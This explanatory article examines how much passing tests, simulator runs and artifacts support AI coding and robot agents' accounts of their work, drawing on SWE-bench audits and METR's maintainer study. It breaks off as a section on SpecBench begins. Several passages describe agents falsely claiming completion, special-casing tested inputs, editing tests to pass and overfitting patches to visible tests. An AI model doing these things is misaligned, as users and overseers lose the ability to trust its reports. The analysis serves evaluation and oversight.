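# Test results and simulator runs as evidence in AI agents' explanations of their work

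## What do AI agents offer as evidence for their work?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions and responding to their results. A coding agent works through a programming task in many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. An embodied agent acts through a body, usually a robot. Both commonly finish by telling a person what they did and why the result should work. A coding agent usually cites passing tests. An embodied agent may cite a successful run in a simulator, a program that computes what would happen if the robot carried out a given plan.

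The person who receives an agent's work has often seen none of it being done. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity, the two coding agents whose evidence this section describes, both let one user run several agents in parallel. In *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, VeitB (2026) announced that users could start a task in the cloud, switch off the laptop and steer the work from a phone. Someone who returns to a finished task has to rely on what the agent left behind.

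### A function and three tests

Programmers build software largely out of functions, named pieces of code that take an input and return an output. Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that gives the number of days in any month of any year. In the programming language Python, the agent might write this:

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        if year % 4 == 0:
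            return 29
        return 28
    if month in (4, 6, 9, 11):
        return 30
    return 31
```

Months are numbered, so 2 is February. The expression `year % 4 == 0` is true when the year is divisible by 4. The agent adds three unit tests to check the function. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result.

```python
assert days_in_month(2023, 2) == 28
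assert days_in_month(2024, 2) == 29
assert days_in_month(2024, 4) == 30
```

The top line runs the function on February 2023 and stops the program with an error if the answer isn't 28. Several tests together make a test suite, which can contain thousands of tests in a large project. Many programs that run test suites print their summary in green when everything passes and in red when something fails, so programmers call a passing suite, like this one, "green".

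The agent runs the tests through a terminal, a text window for typing commands and reading their output. GitHub tells beginners that they will mostly use the terminal to run a project's own commands and read the results. The full record of the agent's messages, commands and outputs during a task is called its trajectory. OpenAI's glossary of Codex terms uses "thread" for nearly the same thing, one session with its prompts, model output and tool activity.

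The agent finishes with a work report, its own account of what it did and checked. In this example, the report might read, "I added the function. All three tests pass." The trajectory contains the test program's actual output, while the report contains the agent's description of it. A statement in the report is an unfaithful claim if the trajectory contradicts it or does not support it.

On a long task, the agent may not be able to see the whole trajectory when it writes the report. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex may make room by summarising earlier material and discarding details that seem less relevant. The agent's claim that "all tests pass" could then be based on its summary of a test run rather than on the output.

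### Codex: files and terminal logs

In May 2025 Codex worked inside a container, a sealed-off environment with a copy of the user's code and no internet access while the agent was in control. It could edit the files and run the tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document for this version, the company trained the model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on real coding tasks, and the model runs tests repeatedly until they pass. The agent therefore used the tests to guide its work, and the results later served as evidence that the work was good.

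When Codex finished a task, the user got a log of its actions and a diff, which shows the lines added to and deleted from each file. OpenAI also trained Codex to cite its actions with links to the files it had changed and the terminal commands it had run, so a user who doubted the sentence "all tests pass" could follow the link and read the output.

In early testing, OpenAI's Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. OpenAI then added training that penalised results inconsistent with the agent's actions and rewarded it for acknowledging missing files and other obstacles. This raised correct admissions of failure from 15% to 85% on artificial tasks of this kind. OpenAI lists the diff and the log as a further safeguard, since they let the user check a claim of completion against what the agent did.

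The product has changed a good deal since then. Willison's *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that its desktop app is now called ChatGPT. Cloud tasks can reach approved internet addresses if the user allows it. In late 2026, OpenAI's main product page, *Build anything with Codex*, advertised agents that use computer and browser tools to verify their work until it meets the user's requirements. The page does not mention citations of terminal logs, though a sales page is a poor guide to whether a feature still exists. OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* describes a summary pane in the app for following the agent's plans, sources and artifacts.

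The mid-2026 version of the manual recommends that users state in the request what must be true before the task counts as done, such as that the tests pass, the program's behaviour changes, or a bug no longer appears. For fixing a bug, it offers a sample instruction to run the smallest relevant test suite and "Report the commands and results." Users can still open the panel to see the diff, but the advice suggests that those who want the exact commands in the work report should ask for them.

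### Antigravity: screenshots, recordings and walkthroughs

Google took a different approach when it launched Antigravity in November 2025. In the launch announcement, Google (2025) described this approach as "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", arguing that scrolling through an agent's raw actions is tedious. An artifact is something the agent produces for the user to inspect, such as a task list, a plan, a screenshot, or a recording of the agent using a web browser. The user can comment on it as they would on a shared document, and the agent takes the comments into account while it continues working.

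Artifacts remain central to Antigravity 2.0, which is now a standalone application with a separate code editor. In its tutorial, Google describes task lists, implementation plans, screenshots of the interface before and after a change, and a final walkthrough that summarises the changes and how to test them. The application also shows diffs, which Google does not strictly count as artifacts. Much of this is optional. The agent writes an implementation plan when the user asks for one with the command `/plan`, and Google says only that the agent "might" take screenshots or write a walkthrough. In another tutorial, Google shows a walkthrough that lists the completed features and validation results.

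The browser recordings show the agent operating the finished page. In a 2025 talk, Hou said that a version of Google's Gemini model does the clicking and scrolling, according to notes published by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers. The user receives a diff and a screen recording. A model that can read images can also check how the page looks and improve the design, so the same browser session gives the agent feedback and the user evidence.

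Google's tutorial goes so far as to say that artifacts "solve the trust gap". Developers used to have to read the code to confirm that an agent had fixed a bug, the argument goes, and now the agent produces an artifact to prove it. "Prove" is too strong, and it is stronger for some artifacts than for others. A screenshot or a recording captures something that happened on a screen. A walkthrough is text that the model composed, so a line in it about passing tests needs backing just as much as the same line in a chat message would. (Neither the announcement nor the tutorial offers data on whether people judge an agent's work better from artifacts than from logs.)

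Even a genuine screenshot can mislead. OpenAI's manual describes a bug in a settings page where the user switches on alerts and clicks "Save", and the page displays "Saved". After a refresh, the switch is off again, because the program sometimes fails to store the change. A screenshot taken just after the click could look identical in the broken and repaired versions. Telling them apart requires a recording that includes the refresh, and the agent will only make one if it, or whoever wrote its instructions, thought of refreshing the page.

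### A plan tried in simulation

It makes sense to try a robot's plan in simulation first, because a robot can't undo a broken glass the way a coding agent can usually undo a bad edit. Suppose a robot arm has to move a mug from a crowded kitchen counter to a shelf. Its software uses camera images to build a model of the scene that gives every object a position, shape, weight and degree of friction. The images give a fair idea of position and shape, but the values for weight and friction may be little more than guesses.

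A planner, the part of the system that chooses actions, then proposes a sequence: grip the handle, lift, swing left, lower the mug onto the shelf. For each small step of time, the simulator computes where the arm and the mug would be, whether they would hit anything and whether the mug would slip. If the arm would knock over the kettle, the planner drops that sequence and proposes another. Once a sequence gets the simulated mug onto the simulated shelf, the real arm carries it out. If the user asks why the robot chose this route, it can answer that the plan succeeded in simulation.

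That answer resembles "the tests pass", but a unit test runs the actual function, though only on a few inputs, while the simulator runs the plan against a model of the kitchen rather than on the actual mug. The model can be wrong about whether the handle is wet. Roboticists call the difference between what happens in a simulator and in the world the sim-to-real gap.

### Three links between a check and a request

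"It works because the tests pass" packs three claims into one sentence, and so does "the plan succeeded in simulation":

1. The agent ran the check on this version of the work.
2. The check passed.
3. Passing the check establishes what the user asked for.

If any one of them is false, the explanation fails, even when the other two are true.

A check doesn't support the agent's current work if the agent never ran it. A less obvious problem arises when the agent runs the tests, sees them pass and then edits the code again. The tests did pass, but on an earlier version of the code. The same problem arises in the kitchen example if somebody moves the kettle after the simulated run.

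An agent may run a check that doesn't pass and still report success. Two tests may have failed, or the test program may have skipped half the suite and the agent counted the skipped tests as passes. A robot may likewise report success after a simulated run that ended with the mug on its side. A complete and genuine trajectory usually shows whether the check ran and whether it passed, because it contains the commands, edits and outputs in order. Codex's citations of terminal logs are most useful for verifying these two points.

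It is harder to check whether a pass means the request was met. A false pass occurs when a check accepts a wrong program or a wrong plan. The output looks like that of any other pass, so someone has to compare the check with the request. *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser* (Ogbemudia, 2026) describes an everyday case involving the part of a website that visitors see. The agent changes the code, then runs the tests and automatic checks for code layout and mismatched data types. They all pass, and the agent reports "Implemented and verified." But nobody has opened the page, so the user still doesn't know whether it looks right or whether its buttons work.

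### Other routes to the same green result

The days-in-a-month function also has a false pass. It treats every fourth year as a leap year, but the Gregorian calendar omits the leap day in years ending in 00 unless the year is divisible by 400. Unlike 2000, 2100 will not be a leap year, so the function returns 29 for February 2100 instead of 28.

None of the three tests could have caught this, because the simple rule is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099. Over the calendar's full 400-year cycle, it gets three of the 4,800 months wrong. The error won't affect a user who wants next month's staff rota, but it will affect one who is calculating payments on a 99-year lease signed in 2026. The user in the example asked for any month of any year, so the function is wrong.

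An honest agent could easily make that mistake. The same green result can also come from a function that makes no attempt at the problem:

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    answers = {(2023, 2): 28, (2024, 2): 29, (2024, 4): 30}
    return answers[(year, month)]
```

This code is a lookup table of the three tested answers, so it passes every test but stops with an error when asked about May 2024. Writing code that recognises the tested inputs without solving the general problem is called special-casing.

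The agent could also change the tests instead of fixing the function, which is called test tampering. Suppose its first attempt ignores leap years and returns 28 for every February, so the test for February 2024 fails. If the agent changes the expected answer in the test from 29 to 28, or deletes the line, the suite will pass even though the function is still wrong. The agent did run a suite that passed, but the altered suite can no longer catch the error.

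Finally, the agent could write the function, skip the tests and report that all three pass. Even if the function were correct, the report would be unfaithful, and the user could not tell from it that the tests never ran.

The work report can be identical in all of these cases. A user who reads the diff has a good chance of spotting the lookup table or the altered test, and a user who searches the terminal log can see whether the agent ran any tests. The missing rule about century years is harder to find because the diff and the log both look normal. The user has to know the rule already or think of trying the year 2100.

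## How much does a passing test show?

The three tests for `days_in_month` specify the function's answer for only three months. They are a partial specification, a description of what a program must do in only some cases. A correct function passes them, but so do the function with the faulty leap-year rule and the lookup table. Each extra test rules out some wrong programs, but as long as one possible input remains untested, a program could pass the whole suite and get that input wrong.

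### Why nobody tests every case

A computer could test `days_in_month` on all 4,800 months of the calendar's cycle in well under a second. Most programs have far too many possible inputs to test them all. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a university computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers (numbers with 27 binary digits). There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that performs a billion multiplications a second could do it in about seven months, but today's processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing every pair of those at that speed would take about 10²² years.

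The circuit would perform almost none of the possible multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to come out right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

Programmers often repeat that conclusion without Dijkstra's argument for it, which is about black boxes, mechanisms that a tester knows only by their inputs and outputs. His remedy was to look inside the box. Someone who reads the code of `days_in_month` can see that it ignores the year unless the month is February, so the one passing test for April 2024 covers every April. A pass is better evidence when somebody has also read the code.

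### Where the right answers come from

Every test also needs a way to decide whether an output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey decades of research on this part of testing, which programmers call the oracle. In `assert days_in_month(2024, 2) == 29`, the oracle is the number 29, and it is only as good as the knowledge of whoever typed it. A person who believes that every fourth year is a leap year might add this test:

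```python
assert days_in_month(2100, 2) == 29
```

The faulty function passes it and a correct function fails.

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* dealt with programs that have no oracle (a way to check whether the output is correct), or whose correct output would take unreasonable effort to find by other means. People often write a program because they can't work out the answer themselves.

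A tester in that position can still check for crashes, which are nearly always wrong whatever the right output would have been. Barr and colleagues also describe metamorphic testing, which checks known relationships between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. For instance, a tester who doesn't know the length of any month can check that the twelve months of a year add up to 365 or 366 days. The faulty function passes that check because its total for 2100 is 366. It fails a stricter check because it counts 146,100 days in any 400 consecutive years instead of 146,097. When no automatic check is available, a person has to judge the outputs, which is slow and expensive.

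An oracle can err in two ways, which Kaner calls a miss and a false alarm in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. A miss occurs when the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm when the tester believes it failed although it behaved properly. Barr and colleagues compare oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. By that standard, an oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. It is easy to make an oracle sound by rejecting every program, or complete by accepting every program, but in general no practical oracle can be both.

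Wrong work can also pass a test suite when all the expected answers are right but a case is missing, as happened with the three original tests.

### How many passes support how low a failure rate?

Under certain conditions, tests can support a claim about how often a program fails, though they can't establish that it never fails. Suppose each use of a program fails with probability *p*, and someone draws test inputs at random from real use. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

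If a program failed on 10% of uses, it would pass 59 out of 59 tests only about once in 500 attempts. If it failed on 5% of uses, it would do so slightly less than once in 20. After 59 passes, a failure rate of 5% or more is therefore hard to believe. Statisticians express this as 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

The general bound comes from finding the value of *p* at which a clean run has exactly a 5% chance:

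(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three hundred passes support a failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 passes a rate below about 0.1%.

Doctors use the same bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might assume its risk is zero. They restricted it to samples of more than 30 patients because the approximation is inaccurate for small numbers. With three tests, 3/*n* would give a bound of 100%. The exact formula gives 63%, so even if the three `days_in_month` tests had been a random sample, they would not have ruled out that the function fails more often than it works.

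Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, criticized this reasoning as applied to software. By the same formula, 45 passes give 90% confidence in a failure rate below 5%. Hamlet thought 45 tests were far too few, and objected that the number stays the same however large the program or its range of inputs. It also isn't clear whether a tester should seek high confidence in a modest failure rate or modest confidence in a very low one.

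### Tests that nobody drew at random

The bound depends on what Hamlet calls the operational distribution, the probability that each input will occur in actual use. Testers have to draw their inputs independently from that distribution, and the same program can have very different failure rates under different distributions.

The faulty `days_in_month` fails once in 1,600 uses for a user whose dates spread evenly over the 400-year cycle, and a tester would need about 4,800 random draws for a 95% chance of hitting a bad month. It never fails for the user with the staff rota. If a program uses the function to draw up the whole payment schedule of a 99-year lease signed in 2026, every schedule includes February 2100, so the failure rate is 100% when a "use" means one complete schedule.

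Hand-picked tests break the assumption. Suppose an agent writes one test for each month from 1901 to 2099. All 2,388 pass, so by the 3/*n* rule the failure rate would be below about 0.13%. That bound doesn't apply to the leases, because the tests all come from years in which the faulty rule happens to work. More tests from the same range would lower the calculated bound without adding any information about 2100.

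Drawing inputs at random from everything the program could accept doesn't solve the problem either. Hamlet gives the example of a radar program. Real radar signals have a structure that random numbers lack, so a test with random numbers may consist almost entirely of signals that no radar would receive. Recorded live signals would be better, just as the payroll department's old files would be better for testing a payroll program, his other example.

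Hamlet's deeper objection applies even to a perfect sample. A large program may consist mostly of special cases, written at different times and with different degrees of care, so good behaviour in one part is no evidence about another. The outer parts of a program also process inputs before the inner parts receive them, so thousands of varied inputs may all reach an inner routine as the same value. Hamlet compares this to drawing only silver-coloured balls from an urn, then learning that it held both brass and steel balls and that a magnet had picked out the steel ones.

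A tester who knows the calendar finds the error in `days_in_month` with one hand-picked test, where random sampling would need thousands. Hamlet calls methods that aim at likely mistakes very useful, and says that programmers have no other systematic way to test individual pieces of code. But these methods don't quantify the remaining risk. Hamlet asks the reader to imagine the programmer as an antagonist who knows the tests in advance. Such a programmer could write a program that passes every test and is still wrong.

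### From a pass to a degree of confidence

A reader who sees "all tests pass" usually wants to know how likely the work is to be right. That depends on how often the agent's work is right to begin with and how often wrong work passes the tests.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 pieces of code an agent writes for a certain kind of task are right. The right ones always pass the tests, and the wrong ones pass 30% of the time. Then 60 right pieces pass, along with 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 72 pieces that pass, 60 are right, or 83%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

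P(right | pass) = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.83

If wrong code always passed, all 100 pieces would pass and 60 would be right, so a pass would leave the user's confidence at 60%. A pass is evidence only to the extent that wrong work would have failed.

The chance that passing code is correct depends as much on how likely the code was to be correct before testing as on the tests. The table shows this chance under several assumptions, assuming throughout that correct code passes.

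| Share of code right before testing | Wrong code passes 10% of the time | Wrong code passes 30% of the time | Wrong code always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 45% | 20% |
| 60% | 94% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a task is so hard that the agent usually gets it wrong, work that passes the 30% suite is still probably wrong. A pass on an easy task barely raises the chance that the work is right, because that chance was already high.

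An 83% chance of being correct may be good enough for one small change, but errors accumulate. Dijkstra noted that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability *p*ᴺ. If errors are independent, ten changes that are each 83% likely to be correct have only about a 16% chance of all being correct.

### Wrong patches that pass

These quantities are hard to measure because somebody has to find out which passing work is wrong. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems). In each task, the agent receives the code of an open-source Python project and an issue, which is a user's description of a bug or a missing feature. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark's operators then run tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests come from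 the project developers' own fix for the issue, and others check that existing features still work. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Because the operators run the tests themselves, there is little doubt that the tests ran and passed, but it is still uncertain whether passing them means that the agent solved the issue.

Researchers had already raised this question about much simpler tasks. In 2023, the EvalPlus project added many more tests to HumanEval, then a standard set of short Python exercises, and the models' scores fell.

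Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the human developers had changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

They then used a language model to write tests that would reveal differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the human fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the passing patches. An issue may have several good solutions, so a difference isn't necessarily an error. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Extrapolating, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

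One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In a certain mode, SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates misfired, so trying to create an ordinary point produced an error. The human developers repaired the check, whereas the tool's patch switched it off. Both patches removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests. They differ only when someone tries to create a point that really does have an imaginary coordinate, which the tool's version accepts.

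In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing tests never reached. They then deliberately produced plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger suites rejected 19.78% of the patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

If the stronger tests were always right, that agent would have solved 62.2% of the tasks and got 37.8% wrong, including 16.6% where the wrong patch passed the original tests. Wrong patches would then have passed 44% of the time, and a pass would have raised the chance that a patch was right from 62% to 79%. These figures are close to those in the invented example above. The calculation is rough because it treats every patch that failed as wrong, and the new tests' oracles may also be mistaken.

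### What maintainers thought of passing patches

The maintainers who look after an open-source project may not want a patch even if it fixes the bug. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers either merge into the project or send back. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which are three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

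The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They could either accept the patch or request changes and give a main reason. METR asked them to ignore whether the patch included its own tests, which made the standard slightly lower than usual.

Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also had them review 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

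After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR summarises the adjusted result by saying maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of these faults changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found faults in the core function of more of its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, the main change was that patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

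A rejection for poor style may or may not count as a false pass, depending on the request. Passing the tests may be enough if the user asked only for the bug to go away, but the tests covered only part of the request if the user wanted a change that the project could adopt and maintain for years. The 24-point gap includes both code that doesn't work and working code that maintainers don't want, so it isn't the share of passing code that has bugs.

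METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after review, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the old human patches. METR found signs that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, but this trend largely disappears among models that were the best available at their release. The study includes no models from 2026, and METR notes that newer models might perform differently.

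In a smaller comparison that METR published in August 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none of them ready to merge.

Only four of the 15 pull requests had passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four acceptable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had averaged on the tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core function. METR calls the time estimates very rough, and four pull requests are far too few for a general figure. Still, the example shows that "it passes the tests" can be true of code that needs another half hour of work.

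### Correct work that tests reject

Tests can also raise false alarms by failing correct code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the tasks outside the 138.

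In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for a diagram generator to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the human developer happened to create for the fix. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without using it fails at the import, before the tests check its behaviour.

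In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The original developers had fixed three problems, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Five months later it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The figure was 27.4% in an automated review with a researcher's final judgment and 34.1% in a review by human engineers. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main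 problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share in the automated review. A post on the forum LessWrong, *swe bench pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

The tests were adequate for their original purpose. A developer who fixes a bug writes tests to confirm that particular fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge every possible fix. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes an issue about a program's help text, which omits one of the program's options. A patch that adds the option to the printed text fails, because the test passes only if the function returns the text as a value, as the original developer's version does. Nothing in the issue indicates this requirement.

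*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how common such tests are by having two language models compare each task's description with its tests. A task was flagged as too strict when both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. On tasks that people had already classified, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs Verified on new models, had earlier estimated that benchmark's error rate at only 5–10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

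Aggarwal and Hu then loosened the strict requirements in the Verified tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some of these were still wrong, because a weaker test also lets more wrong work through. When the researchers forced the same kind of loosening on tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected had missed a case that the original test rightly covered. They therefore treat their corrected scores, which are up to 12 percentage points higher, as an upper limit.

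These results cast doubt on an assumption in METR's study, that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked the assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. That sample is small and comes from three projects, so it doesn't rule out a much higher rate elsewhere. If tests often fail good patches, the gap METR reported is somewhat too large, because some of the failed patches would have been good enough to merge.

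Strict tests that reject some correct code weaken a failure as evidence much more than a pass. In the Bayesian example, suppose again that 60 of 100 pieces of code are right and that 12 of the 40 wrong ones pass, but that the tests now reject a fifth of the right ones. Then 48 right and 12 wrong pieces pass, so a pass gives 80% confidence, only slightly less than before. A failure used to prove that the code was wrong, but now 12 of the 40 failing pieces are right, so an agent that honestly reports a failing test may have done the job correctly.

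Very strict tests can also make a pass misleading. If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't mention, an agent can pass only by guessing the name, inferring it from the surrounding code or remembering it from training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it wrote the code to match.

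## What changes when the agent sees the tests or writes them?

The agents in the SWE-bench studies never saw the tests used to judge their patches, but an agent working for a user usually sees the tests and may have written some of them. It runs them, reads which ones failed, edits the code and runs them again. Researchers call tests that an agent can see or run while it works visible tests, and tests withheld until its work is judged held-out tests. A pass on a visible test is weaker evidence than a pass on the same test held out, even if the agent never tries to cheat.

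### Trying until something passes

The agent in the earlier example got 60 of every 100 tasks right, and its wrong code passed the tests 30% of the time, so a pass gave 83% confidence. Suppose the agent now tries again whenever the tests fail. It solves the same 60 tasks at the first attempt, and on the other 40 each attempt has an independent 30% chance of a false pass. All *n* attempts at such a task fail with probability 0.7ⁿ, so

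P(right | pass within *n* attempts) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ))

With five attempts, the chance that an unsolved task passes at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. About 33 of the 40 unsolved tasks then end in a pass, so the user's confidence should be 64%.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks that end in a pass, out of 100 | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 83% |
| 2 | 80 | 75% |
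| 5 | 93 | 64% |
| 10 | 99 | 61% |

The agent still solves only 60 tasks correctly however often it tries, so all the extra passes are false. This happens even though the tests are no worse than before and the agent has done nothing dishonest.

This happens because some tasks are within the agent's reach and others aren't. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single task with independent attempts. Suppose an attempt is right with probability *p*, and the tests accept right code with probability *τ* and wrong code with probability *f*. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability *a* = *τp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the agent makes *N* attempts and hands in one that passed, the work is right with probability

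(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and *a*/*s* is the chance that a passing attempt is right. Only the second factor depends on *N*. If the agent had a 60% chance of being right on every attempt at every task, a pass would still give 83% confidence after five attempts, and the agent would deliver right work on 83% of tasks instead of 60%.

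Real tasks vary much more in difficulty. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Based on the success rates Iyengar measured for individual problems, it would solve only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had found the same split in short Python exercises. They let models try repeatedly until an answer passed HumanEval's original tests, then checked the passing answers with EvalPlus's larger suite. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of earlier failures. This happened because the easy exercises passed within a few attempts, and the hard ones that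 remained were more likely to produce false passes.

Weaker models also produced more false passes than stronger ones. Some could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited tries. Most of this effect came from exercises with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each right answer a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even if computing was free. In the invented example, the agent should never make more than one attempt, whatever the penalty, because later attempts add only false passes. If the penalty is above 5, the agent would do better not to try at all. All these models are now old, and for some of them, including Code Llama, false passes increased only slowly.

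### Revising code to fit a test

Unlike these models, a coding agent can read the error message before it tries again, so its revision may be a real improvement and the invented example could be too pessimistic. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured what happens on 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, one tool wrote a patch and another, using the same language model, wrote a test from the issue and the old code.

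With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, 229 patches passed the generated test on the first try, but 50 of those failed the benchmark's own tests. The model revised the other 220 patches for up to 15 rounds, and it could see the generated test and its error output. After revision, 22 of them passed the generated test, but 14 of those failed the benchmark's tests. So 78% of the patches that passed the generated test on the first try also passed the benchmark's tests, compared with 36% of those that passed after revision. With GPT-4o, the figures were 67% and 41%.

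One issue comes from Django, whose administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The generated test checked one valid value. The revised patch converted that value correctly and passed, but it displayed a blank placeholder for data that can't be converted. The benchmark's test requires the original data to appear in that case.

The 22 new passes produced a net gain of only five solved issues. Eight of the revised patches were right, but one of those had been right before the revision, and two other patches went from right to wrong. When the researchers hid the test's code from the model, 13 of the 18 revised patches that passed were still wrong. When they also hid their other diagnostic information, 8 of the 14 that passed were wrong.

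The revisions may have fitted the code to the test, or the issues that needed revision may have been harder. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but either is a reason for users to trust a pass less when it follows a string of failures. The sentence "all tests pass" reads the same whether or not failures came first, so the user would have to look for them in the trajectory.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of several repair tools that found it less serious than others had assumed, and on that basis counts every passing patch as a success. The severity depends largely on the tests. When Ahmed and colleagues let Claude revise its patches against the benchmark's own tests for the issue, only 13 of the 223 patches that passed those tests (5.8%) broke an existing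 feature.

### Features that work only one at a time

*SpecBench*, a benchmark released in May 2026 (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues), has agents build whole programs rather than make small patches to working ones. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

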